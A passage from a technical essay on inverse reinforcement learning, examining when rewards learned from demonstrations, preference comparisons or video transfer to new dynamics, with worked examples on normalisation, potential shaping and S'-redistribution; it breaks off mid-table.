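Economists have studied this problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, their counterpart of maximum causal entropy IRL, and call the choice of anchor a normalisation. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes setting one action's payoff to zero as common but "not innocuous", because it can affect predictions about new policies.

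According to *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026), a prediction does not depend on the normalisation if and only if it is the same for all the versions of the model that the normalisation selects from. If the prediction differs between versions, the apparent answer comes from the normalisation rather than from the model or the data.

The example above has two such versions, the true reward and the anchored reward of 1.8 for action a. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 1 for leaving A. Both rewards then give a preference of 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, so both predict that the demonstrator picks a 94% of the time. Suppose instead that someone doubles the reward in A. The true reward there rises from 1 to 2, and the prediction is again 94%. The anchored reward in A is zero, so doubling it leaves the prediction at 86%.

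When the dynamics are unchanged, the predicted effect of a known bonus therefore doesn't depend on the choice of anchor, but the predicted effect of a percentage change does. A change in the dynamics is safe to analyse with any anchor only if it passes the rank check for transfer. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, cover a much wider range of changes, including changes to the set of available actions, and stress that some predictions are identified even when the payoffs are not.

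When several agents interact, predictions about even a simple bonus may depend on how the reward is normalised, although they would hold for a single decision-maker. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a bonus for one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which the other firms experience much like a change in the dynamics.

Other normalisations make similar assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats several of them as one family, in which the analyst fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. With an anchor, the reference policy puts all its weight on one action. Another common choice is to weight all actions equally and set the average to zero. In the three-state example, this gives the earlier shaped reward of 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b, which also fails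 after the swap.

### Carrying an anchored reward to a new environment

Even with a correct anchor, errors in the learned reward can grow when an agent uses it in a new environment. Hao and colleagues compare two ways of limiting this. The *modular* method learns the reward from demonstrations in the source environment, freezes it, and then solves for a policy in the target. The *coupled* method solves the equations for both environments together. In the modular method, any error remaining after fitting the source equations carries over directly to the target reward. The coupled method cancels the leading effect of that error, although mistakes in the estimated source dynamics still matter.

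They tested both in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using no treatment as the anchor. The target environment had altered clinical dynamics, a different discount and a different entropy bonus. These are the results for the smallest set of demonstrations, 2,500 episodes, and the smallest entropy bonus:

| | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target Q-function | 5.41 | 3.17 |
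| Squared error in the target state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Squared error in the source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Loss of the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method estimated the state values far more accurately, but the policy improved by only about 2%. The simpler method may be good enough for someone who only wants a good policy. The more accurate state values matter more to someone who needs to know how well patients would do.

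A third version, which started from the modular solution and learned a correction, also had a policy loss of 0.168, but its squared reward error was 18.6. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to the anchor, which is no treatment. The method calculates each reward relative to this anchor, so an error in the anchor's estimate affects every other action.

Both methods would converge to the same reward with unlimited data, so neither can correct a false anchor. Hao and colleagues take the normalisation as given and study what follows from it. In a real hospital, the anchor function g would have to describe how good or bad it is to leave a patient in each condition untreated for one step, so setting it to zero for every condition would be hard to defend.

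### Assuming that the reward has a simple structure

Another approach is to restrict the whole reward instead of fixing one action. A natural restriction is a state term plus an action cost,

R(s,a) = u(s) + c(a),

which assumes that an action costs the same wherever the agent takes it. This can separate actions from destinations within a single environment. Suppose that the three-state environment had another state, S₂, where a leads to B and b leads to A. If a is equally tiring in S and S₂, comparing the choices in the two states gives the same two equations as watching the demonstrator before and after a swap.

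Whether this works depends on the dynamics. An undetectable change has the additive form only if choosing a instead of a₀ changes the average of Φ over next states by the same amount in every state. If only a constant Φ meets this requirement, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. That is the case in a corridor of five cells where an agent that walks into the wall at either end stays where it is, but not in a corridor of four. If the four cells have potentials of 0, 1, 1 and 2, choosing "right" always leads to a potential 1 higher than choosing "left" does. The demonstrations would therefore look the same whether the agent enjoys choosing "right" or prefers the cells further along.

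Unlike an anchor, this restriction is often testable. In the earlier case of 10 states and 5 actions, there are 40 equations but the additive form has only 13 useful unknowns, 9 for the values of the states and 4 for the action costs. If walking uphill is more tiring than walking downhill, a single cost for walking will probably not fit all the choices. The analyst could then make the cost depend on the slope.

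Assuming that the reward depends only on known features extends the same idea. Rolland and colleagues tested this on an economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Productivity is exogenous, so no number of environments could determine an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, demonstrations from two environments determined all three weights exactly, with no free constant. The result relies on knowing that the reward depends only on these three features. Features that a neural network learns from the same demonstrations can encode the training dynamics, so they don't offer the same protection.

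When the reward changes over time, there is a free number for every state at every step, so the learner needs stronger assumptions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study two:

- The reward changes as few times as possible. This suits a demonstrator who pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another.
- The reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features, so the table of rewards over time has low rank. This suits a demonstrator whose interests stay the same while their relative importance varies.

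For the first, they give an algorithm that works backwards and keeps the reward constant for as long as the demonstrations allow. It finds the smallest possible number of reward changes, but it needs a lot of data. In a grid world with 25 cells and 50 steps, it recovered all five changes from 8 million demonstrations. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 about one.

They tested transfer with the low-rank assumption, using the exact policy instead of a sample of demonstrations. The simulated agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell varied over time, and the new environments added either walls or cells that were hard to leave. A higher score means that a policy better predicts the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

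| Policy | Walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Unchanged from training | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Better of two earlier IRL methods | −1.324 | −1.278 |

The low-rank reward scored close to the best possible in both, although the true reward had the structure that the method assumed. With walls, both earlier methods did worse than the unchanged policy, even though they learned state-only rewards. One of them also assumed that the reward never changed.

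Finally, the learner can use the least-squares method of Cao and colleagues to choose the reward that depends on actions as little as possible. This method assumes the demonstrator chooses actions for where they lead, unless the data show otherwise. The solution is unique up to a constant only if the dynamics pass the rank check for state-only rewards. In the three-state example, the method assigns the whole preference to the destination, while the anchor of zero assigns it all to the action.

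Each assumption can therefore be right for one demonstrator and wrong for another. The table compares the demonstrator from the running example with the earlier one who finds action a tiring. For the earlier demonstrator, taking a reduces the reward by 1, and the rewards in A and B are 2 and 1.5. Both assumptions fit both demonstrators' training data perfectly.

| | Indifferent to actions | Finds a tiring |
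|---|---|---|
| Preference for a in training | 1.8 | −0.55 |
| Best action after the swap | b | b |
| Choice with the anchor at zero | a | b |
| Choice with the least action dependence | b | a |
| Choice after observing both environments | b | b |

An engineer who knows the target dynamics can compute both policies before collecting more data. If they disagree, as they do here, the result depends on the assumption, and demonstrations from a second environment are probably worth collecting. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the true reward can fall outside the range that the two assumptions span. For example, the tiring action's true contribution is −1, but the assumptions span only −0.55 to 0.

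## Letting the reward depend on the next state

A state-action reward can fail under new dynamics because it stores an average over the next states of the training environment. A reward that depends on the next state s' doesn't have to store that average, so potential shaping becomes harmless again. But the extra argument gives the reward many more values, most of which the demonstrations don't determine, so an unrestricted R(s,a,s') has even weaker guarantees than R(s,a). A reward on pairs of states, R(s,s'), avoids part of this problem if the demonstrator doesn't care about actions.

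### Shaping that follows the agent

In the three-state environment, the shaped reward on transitions is 0.9 for arriving in A and −0.9 for arriving in B, so the agent still heads for A after actions a and b swap destinations. Shaping is also harmless when outcomes are random, because the reward has a separate value for each outcome, and these values are averaged using the new dynamics' probabilities.

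A learned R(s,a,s') is therefore safe if it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping and the discount stays the same. But demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee that this is the only difference.

### Rewards that agree only on average

Suppose that in training a reaches A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and that the new environment reverses these probabilities. Here are three possible rewards for taking a in S:

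| | Reward for reaching A | Reward for reaching B | Average in training | Average after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Alternative 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Alternative 2 | 2 | −4 | 0.8 | −2.8 |

The demonstrator responds only to the average reward over next states, so all three predict the same behaviour in training. Moving reward between next states without changing this average is called S'-redistribution.

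Suppose b earns 0.5 with certainty, and A and B return the agent to S with no further reward. In training, a is better than b by 0.3 under all three rewards. After the reversal, b is better by 0.3 under the true reward, but an agent with alternative 1 keeps choosing a. It earns 0.2 instead of 0.5 on each visit to S, so it loses a total discounted reward of 0.3/0.19 = 1.58 out of a possible 2.63. An agent with alternative 2 correctly chooses b, but only by luck.

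Skalse and colleagues prove that even the demonstrator's complete Q-function determines a transition-based reward only up to S'-redistribution, because Q(s,a) averages over the possible next states and doesn't record the outcome for each one. Other data, such as comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, can reveal the separate outcomes.

### How much redistribution can change

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that there is no limit to the effect in the new environment. Let T be the training dynamics, T' the new dynamics, R any reward and L(s,a) any function at all. Then some reward R₂ has the same averages as R under T, and also satisfies

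Σ T'(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = L(s,a)

for every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between T and T'.

The proof takes each state-action pair separately. The values R₂(s,a,s') for that pair must satisfy two linear equations, one fixing their average under T and the other fixing it under T'. These equations can conflict only if one set of transition probabilities is a multiple of the other. Since both sets sum to 1, they would then have to be identical. So a solution exists whenever the probabilities differ, and where they are the same, R₂ can equal R.

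With two possible outcomes, the solution is easy to write down. If a reaches A with probability p in training and q in the new environment, and the training average is m, the reward for reaching A must exceed the reward for reaching B by

(m − L)/(p − q).

For alternative 1, this is (0.8 − 3.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = −4.

If the dynamics change for every state and action, then for any behaviour, some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly will therefore make that behaviour optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the dynamics change even slightly for a single state and action, there are two rewards that fit the same demonstrations but have different optimal policies in the new environment.

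The paper also uses a distance called STARC to measure how far apart such rewards can be. STARC compares how two rewards rank policies, after removing differences in scale. It is 0 when the rankings are the same and at most 1. Whatever the demonstrator does, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 under the new dynamics.

The proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward that averages zero in training but not in the new environment. In the example, one such reward gives −1 for reaching A and 4 for reaching B. Adding any multiple of it to the true reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour in training unchanged. The two alternatives in the table add and subtract it once. In the new environment, a large enough multiple outweighs the true reward, and positive and negative multiples favour opposite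 behaviour.

These are worst cases, and they can require implausibly large rewards. If the probability of reaching A falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, the average reward can drop from 0.8 to −10 only if the rewards for the two outcomes differ by 1,080. If we know that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a change of one percentage point can move an average by at most 0.02, so two rewards with equal averages in training can differ by at most 0.04 afterwards. Limiting the size of rewards is therefore reasonable protection against a slightly more slippery floor, but it offers little protection against a swap.

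Watching the demonstrator in several environments also helps less than it does for R(s,a), where two sufficiently different environments are often enough. The proof of Theorem 4.2 still works with several training environments, as long as the new environment's outcome probabilities are not a weighted combination of those already seen. For an action with 100 possible next states, even after 99 training environments, the action's average reward in a new environment can still take any value. The transfer guarantees of Villin and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on states and actions, so they don't cover this case.

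### Transitions that never occur in training

When the training dynamics are deterministic, each action has one possible outcome. Redistribution is still possible, because a transition with probability zero can have any reward without affecting the average. Gleave and Toyer similarly warn that a learned reward can look like a shaped version of the true one without matching it on transitions that the training dynamics rule out.

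In the three-state environment, the swap requires two rewards that training never used, R(S,a,B) and R(S,b,A). The demonstrations provide no information about either, so the result depends on the values the model assigns to them.

Suppose that the learner penalises large rewards and so finds the same four trained values as in the state-action case, about 0.50 for a, −0.50 for b, 0.45 in A and −0.45 in B. There are at least three natural ways to fill in the rest:

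| How the model fills in the missing rewards | R(S,a,B) | R(S,b,A) | Advantage of b after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them at zero | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Copies the reward for the same action | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Copies the reward for the same destination | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

The true advantage of b is 1.80. A table of rewards with a penalty on their size would leave the missing entries at zero and give the right choice here. A neural network could come close to any of the three, depending on whether it has learned to rely on the action or the next state, which always change together in training. All three models fit the demonstrations equally well.

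The other forms have a milder version of this problem. If the demonstrator can never reach a state in training, no form of reward can be estimated there without further assumptions. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. With R(s,a,s'), the problem can arise even if the demonstrator visits every state and tries every action.

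### Does a reward that transfers everywhere have to be state-only?

Fu and colleagues conclude in Theorem 5.2 that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward r'(s,a,s') that transfers to all dynamics must depend only on the current state. The theorem is false as stated, and the arrival reward of 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B is a counterexample.

More generally, take any state-only reward r(s) and any potential Φ that isn't constant, and let

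r'(s,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

By the 1999 shaping theorem, r' and r have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. r' therefore meets Fu and colleagues' definition of a disentangled reward, even though it depends on s'. It also satisfies the equation in their theorem, in which the two Q-functions differ by a function of the state, because shaping lowers every Q(s,a) by Φ(s) under any dynamics.

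Their proof is meant to show that if r' can depend on the action or the next state, some dynamics will change the optimal policy. Its only example is a reward of 1 for action a and −1 for action b in an environment laid out like the three-state one. Swapping the destinations makes this reward fail, but the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If the same rewards were given for arriving in A and B instead, they would still work after the swap.

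A corrected version has a short proof. Assume that agents are soft-optimal with a known λ, and that every state has at least two actions. Then a learned reward transfers to all dynamics if and only if it equals the true reward plus potential shaping. The shaping theorem gives one direction. For the other, let d(s,a,s') be the learned reward minus the true one. If both rewards give the same policy under some dynamics, the average of d must equal γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s) for some function f, which might be different for different dynamics. Transfer to all dynamics means that we can choose convenient ones:

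1. Let two actions both lead from s to s' with certainty. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so d can't depend on the action, and we can write it as d(s,s').
2. Pick a state x, and let one action lead to x from everywhere, including from x itself. The equations for this action give f(x) = −d(x,x)/(1 − γ) and f(s) = γf(x) − d(s,x). These values are the same whatever the other actions do, so call them Φ.
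3. Let another action lead from s to any state s' we like. Its equation is d(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

This holds for any true reward, including one that penalizes actions. If neither the true nor the learned reward can depend on s', then Φ must be constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct when the true reward depends only on states and the learned reward depends only on states and actions.

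There are some further exceptions for strictly optimal agents, because their behavior doesn't depend on the reward's scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two rewards that are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one state. The first reward is 1 if the agent then stays put and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, while the second is 0.5 if it stays and 1 if it moves. Under any dynamics, the expected reward for that action is either zero under both rewards or positive under both. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, although no combination of shaping and a fixed rescaling turns one into the other.

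Theorem 5.2 does not seem to have a published correction. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for learning state-only rewards, repeats the theorem in an appendix and refers the reader to the original for the proof. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the proof of Theorem 5.1, the companion result about recovering state-only rewards, for not relating f to the discount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* restates the positive result for state-only rewards under stricter conditions, including deterministic dynamics.

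The closest thing to a correction is Proposition 86 in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to this proposition, two rewards agree on every choice between probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. Agreeing on all these choices is a stronger condition than agreeing under all dynamics, since some of those distributions can't come from any combination of policy and dynamics.

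The error matters to the argument for a state-only reward, because a reward that depends on s' can still transfer. The better argument is that we can't distinguish a harmless dependence on s' from a harmful one using demonstrations, as Theorem 4.2 shows.

### Rewards on pairs of states

A reward R(s,s') depends on where the agent was and where it went, but not on the action that took it there, so it can express preferences about routes. Suppose drivers pay a toll to enter town A from town S, while the road from B to A is free. A state-only reward can't charge for one way into A and not the other. A state-action reward can charge for choosing the toll road, but it would also charge a driver who chose that road and then had to divert to B. R(s,s') charges only drivers who go from S to A. It can also penalize climbing a hill more than coming down.

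The pair reward has the same value for two ways of making the same move, such as taking the coast road or the motorway between two towns. It also can't include the effort of pressing one button rather than another. For the demonstrator who finds action a tiring, it therefore incorrectly represents the effort as a dislike of going to A, just as a state-only reward does.

If the demonstrator doesn't care about actions, leaving them out of the reward has a large advantage, because all actions that cause the same transition share one reward value. The table compares the four forms of reward in the three-state environment for the running example's demonstrator, who cares only about states.

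| Form | Values in total | Values used in training | New values needed after the swap | Does every fit transfer to the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| R(s,a) | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| R(s,s') | 9 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| R(s,a,s') | 12 | 4 | 2 | No |

The swapped environment has the same four moves as the original, from S to A and B and back again, so the pair reward needs no new values. If b instead keeps the agent in S, the pair reward has no value for that move, because training never used R(S,S). A state-only reward R(s) still transfers to moves that the demonstrator never made if the training dynamics pass the rank check for state-only rewards.

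Covering the right moves isn't quite enough when outcomes are random. If two pair rewards R(s,s') fit the same demonstrations, their averages over next states differ by expected shaping with some potential Φ. Subtracting the corresponding potential shaping from the difference between the two rewards leaves a remainder that must average zero for every action. This remainder can't vary by action, as it could with R(s,a,s'), so the same set of numbers must average zero for all the actions in a state at once.

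A reward that depends only on the state and next state, R(s,s'), rules out redistribution if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Deterministic environments always meet this condition. The learned and true rewards then differ only by potential shaping on every move that is possible in training. One number per state is still undetermined, as with R(s,a), but here the ambiguity is harmless in any new environment that uses only those moves and the same discount. This holds even if the dynamics aren't decomposable, and it also applies to state-only rewards, which are a special case of R(s,s').

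In the slippery example, suppose that a reaches A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while b always reaches B. Let the true reward be 1 for moving from S to A and 0 for moving from S to B. Replacing these with 0 and 4 keeps the average reward for a at 0.8 but raises the reward for b from 0 to 4. The demonstrator would then prefer b, so the data rule out this replacement.

When there are more possible next states than actions, redistribution can become possible again. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a grid that wraps round at the edges. In training, each move goes in the intended direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, including diagonal ones, and −1 for any step to the left. The other gives −1 for a step straight right or down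 and right, and 3 for a step up and right, with the signs reversed for the mirror-image steps to the left. Both give 0 for steps straight up or down.

Choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 under the second. Both rewards average zero for "up" and "down", so they have the same optimal policy. Changing the 3 to 5 and the −3 to −5 makes the averages equal, so a soft-optimal demonstrator would also behave identically under both. Once the floor stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second. Both rewards are defined on pairs of states, and the new environment uses only moves that were possible in training. Each cell has eight possible next cells but only four actions, so four of its eight rewards can be chosen freely while keeping every action's average the same.

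An engineer who knows both sets of dynamics can check for this before collecting demonstrations:

1. List the moves (s,s') that are possible in the new environment, and confirm that each is also possible in training.
2. For each state, write the training outcome probabilities of its actions as the rows of a matrix, with one column for each possible next state.
3. Compute the rank. If it equals the number of columns in every state, every pair reward that fits the demonstrations transfers, provided that the true reward also depends only on pairs of states.

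If the rank is too low in some state, giving the demonstrator more actions there or making the existing ones more reliable could raise it. On the slippery grid, adding four diagonal moves that always succeed would raise the rank from four to eight.

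## Matching the form to the kind of data

A reward can be learned from demonstrations, from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, or from video with no record of actions, which makes up a lot of robot data. These kinds of data rule out different rewards, so a form that is risky with demonstrations may be safe with preference comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data from one fixed environment. Their model of comparisons has a judge who usually prefers the behaviour with the higher discounted total reward G, but sometimes errs:

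P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures the judge's reliability. The examples below use β = 1.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution, in any combination |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change on transitions the agent can never reach |
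| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change on impossible transitions |

### Comparing whole trajectories

A whole trajectory records everything from a starting state onwards, including where each action led. S'-redistribution moves reward from one outcome to another, which changes the totals of particular trajectories, so the comparisons rule it out. They do not rule out potential shaping, because it lowers every total by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, and the judge cannot detect a change that is the same for every trajectory.

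A reward R(s,a,s') that fits these comparisons therefore differs from the true one only by shaping, at least on the transitions the agent can reach. It transfers to any environment that has the same discount and only those transitions. A reward of this form learned from demonstrations has no such guarantee.

For R(s,a), the result depends on whether outcomes are random. Suppose every trajectory in the three-state environment starts in S. The earlier shaped reward of 0.9 for a and −0.9 for b then gives each trajectory the same total as the true reward does, so the comparisons cannot rule it out, even though it fails after the swap.

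If action a instead reaches A 80% of the time and slips to B otherwise, the judge can compare two trajectories that both begin with a and differ only in whether they reach A or B. Their true totals differ by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the judge picks the one that reached A 86% of the time. When comparing a slip to B with a deliberate move to B by action b, the judge picks each half the time. These two comparisons are evidence that the value lies in the destination, and a state-action reward fitted to them still works after the swap.

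Demonstrations from the same slippery environment do not settle this. Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that soft-optimal policies and noisy trajectory comparisons leave the same ambiguity in state-action rewards. The slippery example is an exception because, as explained earlier, demonstrations, unlike comparisons, allow shaping followed by redistribution.

Varying the starting state also helps. If trajectories can start in any of the three states and the judge compares trajectories with different starts, the potential has to be the same in every state, which leaves only a constant.

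### Comparing fragments of any length

Shorter pieces of behaviour can reveal more than whole trajectories. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the total is zero. If the judge prefers the transition with probability P, then

R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

Repeating this for every possible transition gives the whole reward, with no shaping left over.

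The earlier demonstrator, who finds action a tiring, has rewards of −1 for taking a, 0 for taking b, 2 in A and 1.5 in B. As a judge, this person would prefer taking a to nothing 27% of the time, taking b 50%, leaving A 88% and leaving B 82%. The formula turns these percentages back into the four rewards, and an agent that uses them correctly picks b after the swap.

With comparisons this rich, there is little reason to leave actions out of the reward. R(s,a) can include action costs and still transfer if the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. If the true reward might depend on it, R(s,a,s') is safer, but it needs a value for every transition in the new environment. A simulator could help supply some of these values by showing the judge transitions that the training environment doesn't allow, such as a leading to B.

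The result relies on comparisons that people rarely make, such as whether a single step is better than nothing (the empty fragment). Without the empty fragment, comparing single steps with one another still determines the reward up to an additive constant. The constant is harmless in a continuing problem, but in a task that can end, it affects whether the agent tries to finish.

If all clips have the same length, the reward can become ambiguous again. Suppose every clip in the three-state environment lasts two steps and the judge adds up rewards without discounting. Each clip then contains one step from S and one from A or B, so adding any amount to S and subtracting it from A and B leaves every clip's total unchanged. Three-step clips would reveal the change, because some contain S once and others twice. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work.

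The formula also depends on how the judge errs. Not knowing β only rescales the reward, but assuming the wrong error model can distort it. Suppose the judge answers at random one time in five. The formula would turn a reward of 4 into 2.05 and a reward of 1.5 into 1.12. An action with an even chance of 4 or nothing would then look worse than a certain 1.5, although its average reward is 0.5 higher.

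A judge who never errs provides less information, because the answers reveal only an order. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as 0, 1 and 1.5, but an even chance of the best or the worst beats a certain 1 only in the first case. Comparing longer fragments can narrow down the reward values, for instance by showing that one reward is worth exactly as much as another received twice, but how far depends on the environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar limit when observing an agent that is still learning. If the learner is only known to have low regret in the long run, its behaviour in general reveals only the preferred action in each state. Assuming a specific pattern of errors makes guarantees about the reward possible.

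### Combining sources

Two kinds of data are complementary if each rules out some reward that the other allows. Using both then leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 4.1), because a change to the reward goes undetected only if it affects neither kind of data.

Demonstrations by the person who finds a tiring show only that

R(S,a) − R(S,b) + 0.9 (R(A) − R(B)) = −0.55,

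which doesn't settle what to do after the swap. Suppose that an error-free judge with the same preferences adds that being in A is better than being in B. This answer doesn't settle the matter alone either, because it gives no information about the cost of a. Together they do. If R(A) − R(B) is positive, the equation makes a worse than b by more than 0.55 once the destinations swap.

Combining data sources does not always help. With unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, recorded demonstrations from the same environment add no information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined within one environment, and suggest using data from several environments instead.

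### What people judge when they compare clips

All of these results assume that people add up the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people often do something else. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the second includes damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

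One proposal is that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Regret is the sum over steps of V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where the star marks values under an optimal policy. This model predicted people's choices in a grid-world task better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that suited people better.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model requires the judge to have correct beliefs about the environment. Suppose someone wrongly thinks a grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left comes out next to the treasure on the right. They will approve of moves to the left, and a learner using the regret model will infer that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose instead that people add up the rewards in the clip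 and then add their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the final state's value.

The three accounts predict different answers in the three-state environment. The table shows how often the judge prefers the first of two one-step clips, using the rewards of the running example and correct beliefs:

| Clips compared | Summed reward | Regret | Summed reward plus end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving A, or leaving B | 88% | 50% | 88% |
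| Taking a to A, or taking b to B | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Someone who judges clips by regret is indifferent between leaving A and leaving B because neither clip contains a mistake. Their answers reveal only the advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), and Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage leaves both shaping and S'-redistribution undetermined. So regret-based comparisons, however many there are, determine no more of the reward than soft-optimal demonstrations do. When comparisons are judged by regret, their richness is therefore no reason to include actions in the reward.

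A learner that mistakes regret for summed reward learns the advantage as its reward, which in the example is −1.8 for taking b and zero for everything else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that the exact advantage has the same optimal policies as the true reward in the training environment. They suggest this explains why the usual method works so well despite its poor model of people. After the swap, however, the agent still avoids b and earns −4.74.

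Errors in the estimated advantage can cause problems even when the dynamics stay the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to every step's estimate, and a wrong constant can give a loop a positive total, so that repeating it increases the reward. Knox and colleagues compared using the estimate as a reward with taking the action that has the highest estimate. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method did better. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, reduced the problem.

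If people do add an end value, a learner can estimate rewards and end values separately, but it needs clips of more than one length. One-step clips alone cannot distinguish a reward for arriving in A from the value of being there. In the three-state environment, clips of one and two steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the judge's end values are wrong. A learner that ignored the end values and fitted summed reward to the table's last column would count the value of A twice and be indifferent between a and b after the swap.

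Human data do not yet settle which account is right. Knox and colleagues collected theirs in a deterministic task, where regret equals the value of the starting state minus the sum of the clip's total reward and the value of its end state. The two accounts that include value beyond the clip therefore make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state. Comparing clips with different starting states, as in the table's first row, would distinguish them.

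Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, doubt that people know the optimal policy. They assume that a judge estimates how the policy shown in a clip would continue after it ends. Their method improves a policy directly from these judgements, so it produces no reward to carry to another environment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers getting people to answer according to a chosen preference model. If that works, summed reward seems a better model to teach than regret when the reward has to transfer, because answers that follow it determine more of the reward.

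### Rewards for language models

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is always the old text with that token added. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, a state-action reward can include any potential shaping. Restricting the reward to states doesn't prevent this here, because the text already records every earlier action.

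People usually compare complete replies to the same prompt, which reveals only differences in total reward. Adding 1 to the reward for opening a reply with "No" and subtracting 1 from the reward for the next token leaves every reply's total unchanged. A reward for individual tokens can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly without showing which tokens people liked.

This is mostly harmless, because appending a token works the same way everywhere. It can matter if something interrupts the reply. For example, if a length limit cuts the text off after "No", the extra 1 remains without the later deduction.

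The dynamics between replies are more likely to change, because they include what the user writes next. Knox and colleagues (2023) describe how developers of systems such as ChatGPT learned a reward that depends on the conversation so far and the model's whole reply, then maximised it as though nothing followed. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes more sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the consequences of the reply.

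On that reading, the score also includes the judges' expectations about users. A clarifying question might score well because users normally answer it, but it would be useless in a system that processes documents overnight. Comparing whole conversations could help separate the value of the question from the value of the answer. The learner would then have to deal with random transitions, and according to Assmus and colleagues, methods such as DPO that train a model directly on comparisons do not extend to these.

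### Video and other bodies

Video shows states but not actions, and the actions of a human hand in a recording are ones a robot gripper cannot take. A learner can evaluate only R(s) or R(s,s') from such data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey robot reward models that estimate how far a task has advanced. Their categories include both forms, with some models scoring a single state or clip and others scoring the change between a before and an after image.

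A typical before-and-after reward is D(s') − D(s), where D measures closeness to the goal. Without discounting, this is potential shaping added to a reward of zero, so the total reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends. The reward doesn't depend on which motor command produced the movement, so it suits a robot with a different body.

*Robometer*, a model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), scores each frame of a video against a written instruction. Its training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with human video. The team tested it on 976 new recordings of six bodies, three of which were absent from the training data. The test measured how well the scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation:

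| Training data | Rank correlation |
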